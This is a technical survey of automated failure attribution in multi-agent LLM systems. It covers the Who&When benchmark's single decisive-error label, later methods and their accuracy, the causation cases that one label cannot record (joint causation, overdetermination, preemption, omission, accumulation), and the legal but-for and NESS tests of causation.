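# The Single-Decisive-Error Assumption in Automated Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent AI Systems

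## What automated failure attribution asks for

Automated failure attribution is used to debug systems in which several AI agents work on one task. When such a system gets the task wrong, a program (usually another language model) reads the log of the run and identifies which agent caused the failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally defined the problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and released the first dataset for it, Who&When. Most benchmarks since then have kept their format of one agent and one step per failed run. This format assumes that each failure results from a single decisive error, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites two studies arguing that a single labelled step is often ill-posed.

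### Agents, steps and traces

In this field, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as searching the web or running code, and reads the result before choosing again. A multi-agent system is several agents working together, as Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines it. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and sends out other agents to search in parallel. In other systems, the agents have fixed roles, such as programmer and tester, or take turns in a group chat. The teams in Who&When have at most five agents, but some systems are much larger. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a single mathematical problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems...* (2026).

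Every run leaves a trace, an ordered log of messages, actions and tool results. Each entry is a step, produced by one agent. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an entry into its place in the run, the agent that acted, the content (messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results) and metadata such as the type of record. Traces vary widely in length. In the two halves of Who&When, they average 8.7 and 51.6 steps, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). In LongRCA, a newer benchmark, the average is 156.

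In an invented example, a user asks a team of three agents for a company's annual revenue in euros. The Researcher finds the revenue in the company's annual report, the Analyst converts it, and the Checker approves the answer. The report gives revenue of 500 million dollars, and the exchange rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar, so the right answer is 450 million euros. The Checker does not have the report. Its instructions are to redo the multiplication and confirm the currency.

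| Step | Agent | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Finds 500 million dollars | Reads the wrong column and finds 600 million dollars |
| 2 | Analyst | Multiplies by 0.90 to get 450 million euros | Multiplies by 0.90 to get 540 million euros |
| 3 | Checker | Redoes the sum and approves | Redoes the sum and approves |

### Why developers want the faulty step located for them

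Nothing in the failed run looks broken. The arithmetic is right and the Checker did its job, but the user receives a wrong number, stated confidently. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the line that went wrong, whereas an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. A test of the final answer would show that 540 is wrong, but not which of the three agents to fix.

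A person can find the mistake in a three-step trace in a minute, but real traces can be much longer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs for *LongRCA Bench* and had people mark the root cause in each. The root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that engineers still do most of the diagnosis of such runs by reading long, interleaved logs. The work is slow and requires knowledge of both the task's subject and the software.

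Duan and colleagues point out that mistaking a later symptom for the origin of a failure leads developers to debug the wrong component. In this example, the number 540 first appears at step 2, so a hurried reader might wrongly blame the Analyst and spend an afternoon rewriting its instructions.

Diagnoses can also help improve agents automatically, without an engineer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) passed the output of its attribution method to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own pipeline. The method supplies an explanation and an error category along with the agent and step, so the gain does not measure the value of identifying the agent and step alone.

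### The Who&When definition

Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute a failure to a decisive error, which they define as one where correcting it, and nothing else, would have turned the failure into a success.

It starts from a system whose agents take turns, so that exactly one agent acts at each time step t. A full run is a trajectory, written τ, which alternates between the states of the system and the actions that the agents take:

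τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

An outcome function Z labels each trajectory τ as a failure, Z(τ) = 1, or a success, Z(τ) = 0, with no partial credit.

If agent i made a mistake at step t, the intervention replaces that action with a correct one and leaves everything before t unchanged. The rest of the run then unfolds from the changed state, producing a trajectory denoted τ′(i, t). Its later steps may differ from the original because later agents receive different input.

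The decisive-error indicator, Δ, compares the two outcomes:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

Many mistakes score 0. If the Researcher had first misspelled the company's name, got no results and searched again, the misspelling would be the earliest error in the trace, but correcting it would not change the answer.

All the agent–step pairs that score 1 go into a set:

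C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i, t) = 1}

The last stage reduces the set C(τ) to one label by choosing the earliest decisive error, which is the pair with the smallest t. That pair consists of the responsible agent i\* and the decisive step t\*.

In the revenue case, Z(τ) = 1 because 540 is wrong. If the Researcher had passed on the correct figure of 500 million dollars in step 1, the Analyst's same multiplication would have given 450 million euros, and the Checker would have approved it. The failure becomes a success, so Δ(Researcher, 1) = 1. Steps 2 and 3 contain no mistake to replace, provided each agent is judged by its instructions and the information it had at the time, which is the standard Luo and colleagues give their model. The Analyst had no way of knowing that 600 was wrong. The set C therefore has one member, and the label is "Researcher, step 1". For a failure like this, a single label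 is all the developer needs, because it points directly to how the Researcher handles tables.

The benchmark contains similar real cases. In one described by Deng and colleagues, the task was to count the films that appeared in both of two box-office rankings. An agent, WebSurfer, retrieved a ranking table at step 12. At step 16 another agent, Assistant, compared the lists and left out *Demon Slayer*, tenth in the domestic ranking, in favour of *Wonder Woman 1984*, ranked just below it. The answer given at step 19 was five films, but the correct count was six. The table from step 12 was right and step 19 only repeated the count, so the failure is attributed to Assistant at step 16, as in the human annotation.

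However, C can have more than one member. Suppose the Checker has a copy of the annual report and an instruction to compare the figures, but approves 540 without opening the report. Correcting the Researcher would still make the run succeed, and so would correcting the Checker, which would then have found the discrepancy and sent the answer back. C now contains two decisive errors, but the label is still "Researcher, step 1" because step 1 comes first. The answer is unique only because of the rule to take the earliest member, which is a convention for choosing among causes. C can also be empty, because some failures would still occur whichever single step was corrected.

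### The dataset and its two measures

Who&When consists of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. 126 of the logs come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically for the task, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, which engineers designed by hand. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that test general-purpose assistants on skills such as finding and combining information from the web. The CaptainAgent logs have 5 to 10 entries, while the Magentic-One logs have as many as 130.

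Three human experts labelled the logs in three rounds, each time naming the responsible agent and the decisive step and briefly explaining their choice. Following a shared guideline, they noted the cases they were unsure of, then discussed and voted on them as a group. They applied the counterfactual test by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems, and later researchers have questioned how reliable some of the labels are.

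The benchmark measures step accuracy, the share of logs in which the predicted step is exactly the annotated one, and agent accuracy, the share in which the predicted agent is the annotated one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is coarser because an agent may act many times in one trace, so a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent. Step accuracy treats a near miss the same as a prediction that is far off. When Deng and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 read each log in one pass, it identified the exact step in 17.9% of cases but came within one step of it in 46.7%. A developer reading the log would probably find the error in many of those near misses.

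### First results, and results since

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three simple ways of using a language model as the judge. All-at-Once gives the model the whole log in a single call. Binary Search has the model choose which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. Step-by-Step gives the model the log one entry at a time and stops at the first entry the model flags as wrong. This uses many tokens because each call repeats all the earlier entries.

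The best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy 14.2%. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* also reports that some methods did worse than random guessing, and that o1 and DeepSeek R1, the strong reasoning models of the time, were not good enough for practical use. The two headline numbers belong to different methods:

| Method | Agent, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, algorithm-generated | Step, hand-crafted |
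|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-Step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% figures are averages over the two halves of the dataset, the first for All-at-Once and the second for Step-by-Step. No single method achieved both figures. The prompts may have affected the results, since neither included the counterfactual question. In All-at-Once, the model had to identify the agent directly responsible and where that agent first made a mistake, and it had to choose a single agent even if none had made an obvious one. In Step-by-Step, the model had to judge whether the latest entry contained an error that could hinder the work, and a harmless early slip can easily meet that test.

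Recent papers have since surpassed those figures. Among them, Deng and colleagues report the highest results on all 184 logs, at 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Their method first maps which steps used which earlier ones, then traces those connections forwards and backwards from suspicious steps. Luo and colleagues reached 69.6% and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, using a method designed to limit the amount of text. Comparisons between papers need some care because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, which a developer often does not have, while Bakish and colleagues withheld it.

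Finding the exact step is still hard in long traces. Bakish and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the answers, and it found the exact step in 55.2% of the short algorithm-generated logs and 29.3% of the longer hand-crafted ones. Luo and colleagues did not give the model the answers, and their best exact-step result on the still longer traces of LongRCA Bench was 23.6%.

The source of the failures also matters. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to the original dataset, has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. Scores on it are far higher. Duan and colleagues trained a small classifier on word patterns and found the exact step in 90.9% of its text traces. The same approach found the exact step in only 27.1% of traces in TraceElephant, the benchmark of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which keeps the one-agent, one-step label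 but uses failures that arose on their own. TraceElephant has far fewer training examples (218 against 6,257), which may explain some of the gap. But inserted errors also seem to be detectable from superficial cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that let a predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without checking one step against another.

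## The case for naming one agent and one step

When a multi-agent system fails a task, its developer must decide what to change first, and naming one agent and one step gives a direct answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed this format for that purpose. They argue that increasingly detailed benchmarks gave developers more scores, but someone still had to work out by hand which part of the system needed improvement. The label names an agent first because agents are the basic units of these systems, and the step then shows what that agent did wrong. The study's three annotators spent about 84 hours on the 184 logs, or nearly half an hour per log, although two-thirds of the logs have ten entries or fewer.

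*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a root cause as the first divergence from a correct execution, and argues that finding it shows developers where to intervene. A fault in the model calls for more training, a fault in the harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) calls for a redesign, and a fault in the grader calls for repairing the test.

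Near misses can be useful too. In the first Who&When experiments, All-at-Once came within five steps of the labelled error in 43.1% of the long hand-crafted logs, about ten times as often as it found the exact step.

Knowing the step also makes it easier to identify the type of error. Duan and colleagues kept the predicted agent and step fixed and varied only the text given to their error-type classifier. Agent, step and type were all correct in 77.5% of traces when the classifier was given only the predicted step, compared with 69.3% when it was given the whole trace, which mixes the error with its consequences. The test used the inserted errors in *Who&When Pro*, so the benefit may be smaller for natural failures.

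### Why later errors are often symptoms

One mistake can leave wrong values in many steps. In the failed revenue run, a list of every step with a wrong number would have three entries, but the developer needs to fix only one mistake.

In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a model to sort suspicious steps into those that introduce an error, those that carry it forward, and those that only expose it to the user. Mistakes that an agent later corrected have their own category, because fixing them would not have prevented the failure.

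*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of 95 failed runs that relied on AI tools for annotation, offers some support for this picture. Faults mostly entered early and then persisted. Agents detected a fault in a third of the runs, but their response never removed it. However, the faults often entered before the step that human annotators had called decisive. Most of the traces also contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it. In such runs, improving a later check might work as well as fixing the original mistake.

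### One label is easy to score and to learn from

A program can score a single label by checking whether two numbers match. Scoring a list of causes is harder because someone must decide how much a missed cause matters compared with a false one. Jiang and colleagues faced this choice with a second dataset, from telecommunications, in which a trace can have several root causes. SIRCA improved on the strongest competing method by 32.5% in recall (the share of true causes found), but by only 9.6% in F1, which also penalises false causes.

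Labels also serve as training data. Duan and colleagues train their classifier by comparing the labelled step with every other step in the same trace, so each trace provides many examples. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) keeps only single-error traces in its attribution data, which removes the ambiguous cases. But training does not strictly require one label per trace. The classifier of Duan and colleagues also accepts several labelled steps per trace, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) avoids step labels in training because expert labelling is expensive. Its method learns from runs known only to have failed, although it still returns only the highest-scoring step.

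Easy scoring also has a weakness, because a method can score well by guessing the position if the labelled steps tend to fall in similar places. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies position as the main confound in this task and therefore reports accuracy as a gain over a positional guess. Even random guessing finds the exact step in 19.1% of the short algorithm-generated logs.

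Labels that are often wrong for single runs may still be informative over many runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues counted how often each method blamed each agent across the 58 Magentic-One logs. All three methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent that made decisive errors most often, and two of the three also got the top two agents right. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which agent to improve first, even though each method found the exact step in fewer than 9% of those logs. However, the result covers only one system with a handful of agents, and a method that tended to blame WebSurfer regardless of the log would also have ranked it first.

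### Choosing among several decisive errors

The earliest-error rule may be a convention, but it is a practical one. Correcting the earliest error keeps later agents from working with bad input, and the rule gives every benchmark user the same way to choose among several candidate errors.

Researchers choose the decisive error in different ways. When several agents had erred, the annotators of Who&When had to select the most severe mistake, which need not be the earliest. *CoEvo-RSI* defines the decisive step as the one where the failure becomes unrecoverable. In the version of the revenue example where the Checker has the annual report but never opens it, the earliest decisive error is the Researcher's. Under *CoEvo-RSI*'s definition, the decisive step is instead the Checker's approval at step 3, because the run was recoverable until then.

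### How newer methods search for the same target

Many of the methods published in 2026 keep the target and try to find it more reliably. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a method called EMFA that adopts the Who&When definition, including the earliest-error rule. It has five stages:

1. EMFA finds the step where the failure became visible. A language model first works out from the task alone what a successful answer must satisfy. EMFA then looks backwards through the last five steps for the latest one that answers the question. If the run reached its length limit without an answer, it takes the last step. In the revenue example, the visible failure is step 3, where the Checker approves 540 million euros.
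2. EMFA maps how information moved. The model groups the steps into subtasks and links two steps if the later one used something that the earlier one produced. In the example, the dollar figure links step 1 to step 2, and the euro figure links step 2 to step 3.
3. EMFA traces the failure through this map. It follows the links backwards from the visible failure to collect the steps that fed into it. The model then reads those steps in their original order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. EMFA also looks separately for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress. A loop may contain no wrong value to follow, so tracing information alone could miss it.
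4. EMFA selects up to four candidates. Up to two come from the traced errors, with priority for the earliest uncorrected one that affected later work. A later wrong step qualifies only if it adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes an important decision about how the run continues. Up to two more candidates come from the loops, where EMFA looks for the step that started or sustained the repetition.
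5. EMFA checks the candidates with a counterfactual question. For each one, the model judges whether the smallest repair of that step would have led to a successful answer. If several repairs would work, fixed principles favour the step that introduced the error over steps that carried it out, spread it or exposed it. In the example, the Researcher's step 1 passes this test.

EMFA never reruns the system, so its last stage only predicts what would have happened. Liao and colleagues point out that the Who&When annotators also relied on judgement. The check is therefore suitable for matching the benchmark's labels, but it does not establish that the repair would work.

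Better candidates make EMFA much more accurate. With its full search for candidates, it found the exact step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones. When the researchers kept the final check but simply asked the model for candidates, those scores fell to 29.4% and 19.0%. Leaving out the search for loops lowered the short-log score to 33.3% but barely changed the long-log score. These results all come from GPT-4o. Three newer open models scored about ten points lower on the short logs, so the prompts may suit GPT-4o particularly well.

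DeFA, Deng and colleagues' method, starts from suspicious steps anywhere in the trace, whereas EMFA starts from the visible failure. For a long trace, DeFA gives the model one segment in full and summaries of the rest, so the model can check whether later agents used or corrected a result. Before attributing the failure to a step, the model also checks whether a correct action was feasible at that point.

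CoLFA, from Luo and colleagues, finds the connections with fixed rules. It works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, identifiers or quotations that recur in the log. A model then reads the selected steps in a single call. This takes about 7,000 tokens per Who&When log, whereas the competing method that used the most tokens in the same tests took 141,000. But the model can choose only among the selected steps, so CoLFA cannot find an error in a step that its rules leave out.

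Extra searching helps only when the model has left evidence unread. Raj and colleagues repeatedly prompted models to challenge their diagnosis and look for unread evidence. On records with a median length of 286,000 tokens, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608. On the short Who&When logs, the same prompting lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. GPT-5.5 had already read nearly everything in those logs, and the researchers suggest that further prompts only pressured it to change its answer.

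### Current accuracy on Who&When

The best methods now find the exact step in roughly half of the logs. The table gives percentages for the three methods, listing the short algorithm-generated logs and the long hand-crafted ones separately where possible. The combined EMFA figures are weighted averages of its results on the two types of log.

| Method and model | Correct answer given? | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs | Exact step, all | Agent, all |
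|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Not listed as an input | – | – | 52.7 | 72.3 |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 54.8 | 29.3 | 46.7 | 66.3 |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 69.6 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | No | 50.0 | 32.8 | 44.6 | 69.0 |

Each log counts for about half a percentage point, so CoLFA's best step result differs from EMFA's by only four logs. The difference in setting could easily matter more. In the original experiments, showing the correct answer raised Step-by-Step's score from 15.3% to 25.5% on the short logs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case, but their results include exceptions. On the long logs, for example, Step-by-Step did slightly better without it.

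SIRCA, from late November 2026, may have raised the scores further. Jiang and colleagues report relative gains of 36.6% on the short logs and 13.5% on the long ones over the strongest competing method on each. A relative gain of 36.6% would raise a score of 30% to about 41%. SIRCA normally starts from a user's complaint, but Who&When has none, so the method generates a substitute from the available information about the failure.

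Better models and better prompts account for part of the progress since 2025. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in 28.3% of all logs with the original All-at-Once prompt and in 43.5% with A2P, a prompt that has the model propose a cause, make a minimal correction and predict the outcome. CoLFA scored less than three points higher than A2P but used fewer tokens.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* reports even higher scores for plain prompting on the hand-crafted logs. Claude Opus 5 identified the agent in 82.1% of them and the exact step in 35.7%, and Opus 4.8 reached 39.3% for the step. These scores do not show that plain prompting beats the specialised methods, because the study's hand-crafted logs average 29 steps, compared with 51.6 in the full set, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only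 28 logs.

### Do models encode the step without reporting it?

The same study, from October 2026, tested whether low scores mean that a model lacks the information it needs. The researchers recorded the internal activations of seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as the models read each log. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the labelled step from those activations.

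The probes did much better than the models' written answers, a difference the study calls a "knows-but-won't-say gap". On the short logs, the probes found the exact step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the best of three prompting strategies found it in 11% to 24%, depending on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe scored 47.6% and the best prompting strategy 14.3%.

The researchers also tried to make the models use this information. Attention heads are components that control which earlier text a model draws on. The researchers looked for heads that tended to attend to the labelled step, then fed the location into other heads that strongly influence the written answer. This intervention, called grafting, raised Qwen's exact-step score from 14.3% to 30.2%. It needs labels to select the heads, but not to analyse a new log.

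This is encouraging for defenders of the format, because some of the difficulty may lie in getting an answer out of the model, which better methods could fix. But the probes don't establish that the model "knows" the answer. They were trained on the benchmark's own labels, so they could have picked up position or wording associated with a labelled step, without any information about what caused the failure. The gap may be different in the largest models, which the study did not probe.

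### What the format assumes about causes

The single-label format assumes that at least one correction would have been enough by itself to prevent the failure, and that this correction applies to a step in the trace. The format still allows for more than one mistake, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues found mistakes by several agents in many of their logs.

The meaning of "enough by itself" depends on what happens after the correction. In the original definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Liao and colleagues instead let the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. The difference matters if the Researcher reads the wrong column and the Analyst independently uses an old exchange rate. Under the original definition, correcting the Researcher also makes every later action correct, so the Researcher's error is decisive. Under Liao and colleagues' definition,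 the Analyst still uses the old rate and the answer is still wrong, so neither correction is enough by itself. Taken literally, the original wording would make even a harmless early slip decisive, because correcting it would also make every later action correct.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, responds to the objection that failures can have several causes by saying that the agent–step pair can be extended to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes. Part of this extension would be easy, since a benchmark could publish the whole set C of decisive errors instead of only the earliest. But each error in C is identified by correcting it alone, so C would still miss the Researcher's and Analyst's errors in the unfolding version of the example, where only correcting both would save the run. Qi and colleagues criticise most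 existing methods for assuming a single cause and a single effect, and call for research on sets of responsible agents and on how to divide responsibility among them.

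## What a single label cannot record

Small changes to the revenue example break the single-label format's assumptions. In every version below, the right answer is still 450 million euros, which is 500 million dollars converted at 0.90 euros per dollar.

### Five ways to get the revenue wrong

1. Joint causation: two errors were each needed for the failure. The Researcher sends "500 million" without a currency, and the Analyst assumes the figure is already in euros instead of asking. The Checker sees an answer in euros and approves 500.
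2. Overdetermination: two errors were each enough for the failure. The Researcher takes the figure for the wrong year, 480 million dollars, and the Analyst uses a wrong exchange rate of 0.80. The answer is 384. Correcting only the year would make it 400, and correcting only the rate would make it 432.
3. Preemption: one error produced the failure and cut off another that would have produced it anyway. The Researcher is right, but the Analyst uses a rate of 0.80 and gets 400. The Checker should redo that multiplication. Instead it ignores the Analyst's work, converts the 500 million itself at a wrong rate of 0.70, and sends the user 350. It would have done this whatever the Analyst had written.
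4. Omission: nobody takes a required action. The Researcher and the Analyst correctly reach 450, but only the Checker can release an answer to the user, and nobody calls the Checker. The run ends without a reply.
5. Accumulation: several errors add up, although each would be harmless alone. Five agents summarise the Researcher's findings one after another before the Analyst sees them, and each summary lowers the figure by 1.5%. The user accepts any answer within 5% of the truth. The answer is 417, which is 7.3% too low. Correcting one summary leaves an error of 5.9%, which is still too large, and correcting two leaves 4.4%.

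Only the accumulation task allows a margin of error. The other four need the exact figure.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system for investigating accidents involving teams of AI agents and robots. They argue that overdetermination, preemption and omission are routine in such accidents, and that naming a single culprit misrepresents all three.

### Two readings of one definition

The two versions of the decisive-error test differ in how later agents behave after a step is corrected. In what can be called the rerun reading, they respond to the corrected step but still make their own mistakes. The original wording in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* suggests the idealised reading, in which later agents also do their own jobs correctly.

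In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt the idealised reading. They study memory systems, which store facts from long conversations so that a language model can use them later. To define a decisive error, they suppose that a faulty operation's output is replaced with the correct one and that every operation downstream then works perfectly. They never carry out this procedure because, they explain, rerunning everything downstream would require too many resources, and the later parts of the system might still fail after the correction.

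The two readings give different labels for the same runs:

| Variant | Answer sent (million euros) | Label on the rerun reading | Label on the idealised reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation | 500 | Researcher, step 1 | Researcher, step 1 |
| Overdetermination | 384 | None | Researcher, step 1 |
| Preemption | 350 | None | Analyst, step 2 |
| Omission | No answer | None | None |
| Accumulation | 417 | None | First summary |

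In the joint case, both errors pass the test on either reading, so the earliest-error rule selects the Researcher's error and leaves the Analyst's out of the label. A developer who follows the label will make the Researcher state the currency, but the Analyst will still assume euros whenever another source omits the currency.

*MemTrace* encountered this problem while building its benchmark. One of the memory systems, EverMemOS, searches for relevant memories and then has a language model judge whether the results are sufficient. Sometimes the search misses a key memory and the model judges the results sufficient anyway. *MemTrace* considered it ambiguous which step was to blame, so it merged the two into a single recorded operation. The merged label is easier to agree on, but a developer can no longer tell from it whether to work on the search or the judgement.

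The overdetermined run resembles the earlier example of a wrong column and an old exchange rate. There is a decisive error only under the idealised reading, in which correcting the Researcher also repairs the Analyst's rate. Correcting the Analyst doesn't repair the Researcher's earlier error, and the answer is still wrong, at 432, so the label names only the Researcher. Yet the wrong year alone would have put the answer off by 18 million euros, and the wrong rate alone by 50 million.

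In the preemption case, the idealised reading assumes that if the Analyst is corrected, the Checker also behaves properly and approves 450. Correcting the Checker instead leaves the Analyst's 400 in place. The label is therefore "Analyst, step 2", even though the Analyst's number never reached the user and had no influence on the number that did.

In the accumulation case, the idealised reading makes the first four summaries decisive but not the fifth, although all five contain the same mistake. Correcting the fourth, for example, also makes the fifth accurate, and the three remaining errors add up to only 4.4%, which is too little to cause the failure. Correcting the fifth leaves four earlier errors, which are still enough to cause it. The earliest-error rule then keeps only the first of the four decisive summaries.

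The format can therefore fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy. First, it can leave out a real cause, as it does with the Analyst in the joint case. Publishing every decisive error would fix this. Second, no step may qualify as a cause, even when the trace contains obvious mistakes, because no single correction is enough to prevent the failure. The test then has to allow several corrections at once. Third, when the failure is an omission, there may be no faulty step to label, in which case no rule for choosing among the steps can give the right answer.

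### When the missing action has no step

Under the annotation guideline for Who&When, annotators had to choose a single agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Someone labelling the run that had no Checker would therefore have to name the Researcher or the Analyst, although both did their work correctly.

A single label can record an omission when one agent was responsible for acting. If the Analyst's instructions included calling the Checker, then step 2 contains a mistake, and "Analyst, step 2" is a good label. A single label fails when the software that runs the team should have made the call, because that software is not an agent and has no entry in the trace. It also fails when any of several agents could have made the call.

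Some omissions can be traced to a specific step. *MemTrace* includes an error analysis of Mem0, another memory system, in which an assistant gave the user a list of music venues in Portland. The operation that should have stored the list ran but returned nothing, so the system could not recall the venues later. A developer can point to that operation, whereas the Checker that was never called left no record.

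Two recent approaches represent missing actions directly. *Dittany* (2026), a framework for repairing multi-agent applications, compares the results a task requires with those that exist so far. If planned work can still supply a missing result, the system schedules that work or waits for it, and if a prerequisite is missing, it changes the plan. In the revenue run, the missing result would be an approved answer, and the system could try to obtain one without deciding who was at fault. Du and Chen instead add a variable to their causal model for each required action that nobody took, such as a supervisor's order to halt a machine, so they can ask what would have happened if the supervisor had given the order. Both approaches need a list of required results or duties, which many agent teams don't have.

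### Minimal repair sets

If one correction is not enough, the natural next step is to look for groups of corrections. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, define the target precisely. Let S be a set of steps to correct together, and let h(S) be 1 if the rerun then succeeds and 0 if it fails. S is a minimal repair set if

h(S) = 1, and h(T) = 0 for every smaller set T contained in S.

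The second condition requires every correction in the set to be needed, but the set doesn't have to be the smallest one available. The same failure can therefore have one minimal repair set with a single step and another with two. On the rerun reading, a decisive error is a minimal repair set with one member.

| Variant | Minimal repair sets |
|---|---|
| Joint causation | {Researcher} and {Analyst} |
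| Overdetermination | {Researcher, Analyst} |
| Preemption | {Analyst, Checker} |
| Omission | {call the Checker} |
| Accumulation | Any two of the five summaries (10 sets) |

A developer can use the sets to determine whether to choose between two repairs or make both, which the single label could not record. Handling the omission requires a small extension to the definition, which covers changes to existing messages but would also have to allow new ones.

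Li and colleagues name their test cases for the repairs needed, which can be confusing because the usual terms describe causes. Their "Joint-AND" cases need both repairs, so they are overdetermined failures. Either repair fixes an "Alternative-OR" case, so those failures are jointly caused.

Researchers built 90 small failures in which one agent passes work to two others and a fourth combines the results. A third of the failures needed two repairs. Trying one correction at a time never recovered the right answer for those 30, while the researchers' own method, which also tries pairs, found the complete set of repairs in all 90. The same pattern appeared in 24 runs with a real but very small language model. The failure of single corrections is almost true by definition, since a method that returns only single steps cannot return a pair. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves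 and kept the clean messages to swap back in. The experiment therefore shows that the complete set of repairs is well defined and that a program can find it under ideal conditions, but natural failures would be harder.

To limit the search, their method considers a pair of steps only if the two come from different agents, neither feeds into the other, and their effects meet later. In the revenue example, the Analyst's step depends on the Researcher's, so the method would never try correcting both. On 30 further test cases with two errors in sequence, it returned no answer.

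*MemTrace* has a similar limitation. Its appendix proposes a "decisive error set" for failures that no single correction can fix, such as a question that combines facts from several users' memory stores when more than one store contains an independent error. But the definition requires everything upstream of the set to be correct and assumes that everything downstream works perfectly. The Analyst is downstream of the Researcher, so the decisive error set for the overdetermined run is just the Researcher, the same answer as before. If a fourth agent had looked up the exchange rate while the Researcher was reading the report, both approaches could have recorded the two errors, even though only the order of work would have changed and the mistakes and final answer would have been the same.

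### The but-for test and its counterexamples

Lawyers faced these problems long before AI agents existed. Under the common legal "but for" test, a defendant's conduct caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, notes that many legal texts still endorse this test, although it is "painfully inadequate as a general definition".

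In a causal model, each event is a variable, and an equation determines its value from other variables. C = c is a but-for cause of E = e if both actually happened and setting C to some other value c′ changes E. The decisive-error test has the same form, where C is the agent's action, c′ is the correct action, and E changes from failure to success.

However, the match holds only on the rerun reading. In the causal model, the test changes one variable and leaves the equations for all the others unchanged. The idealised reading also changes how every later agent behaves. If the run then succeeds, those other changes may be the reason, as when correcting the Researcher also silently repairs the exchange rate.

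The best-known counterexample to the but-for test is a house that burns down when two fires reach it together, each large enough to destroy it. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so under the test neither fire was a cause. The same problem arises with the wrong year and the wrong exchange rate, because either error alone would have caused the failure. In a standard example of preemption, someone drinks poison and is shot dead before it takes effect. Without the shot, the victim would have died of the poison, so the test doesn't count the shot as a cause either, even though it plainly killed them.

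These examples show that an event can be a cause without passing the but-for test. They give no reason to doubt that events which pass are causes, and Beckers treats passing as sufficient for causation. In failure attribution, then, an error that passes the test on the rerun reading is a cause, but an error that fails it may be one too. An agent's error may therefore have caused the failure even when the list of decisive errors is empty.

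### The NESS test

The main alternative is the NESS test, which Wright (1985) developed in *Causation in Tort Law* from earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, hence the name. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's work the most successful and influential of its time on actual causation in tort law. According to Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, courts increasingly use the test, including the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

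*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states it in terms of sets. A is a cause of B if there is a set S of events such that:

- every event in S actually happened, and A is one of them;
- S is sufficient for B;
- S without A is not sufficient for B.

A passes the but-for test if the outcome would not have occurred without it, given everything else that happened. It passes the NESS test if it was necessary to some group of events that was enough for the outcome, even if other groups were also enough.

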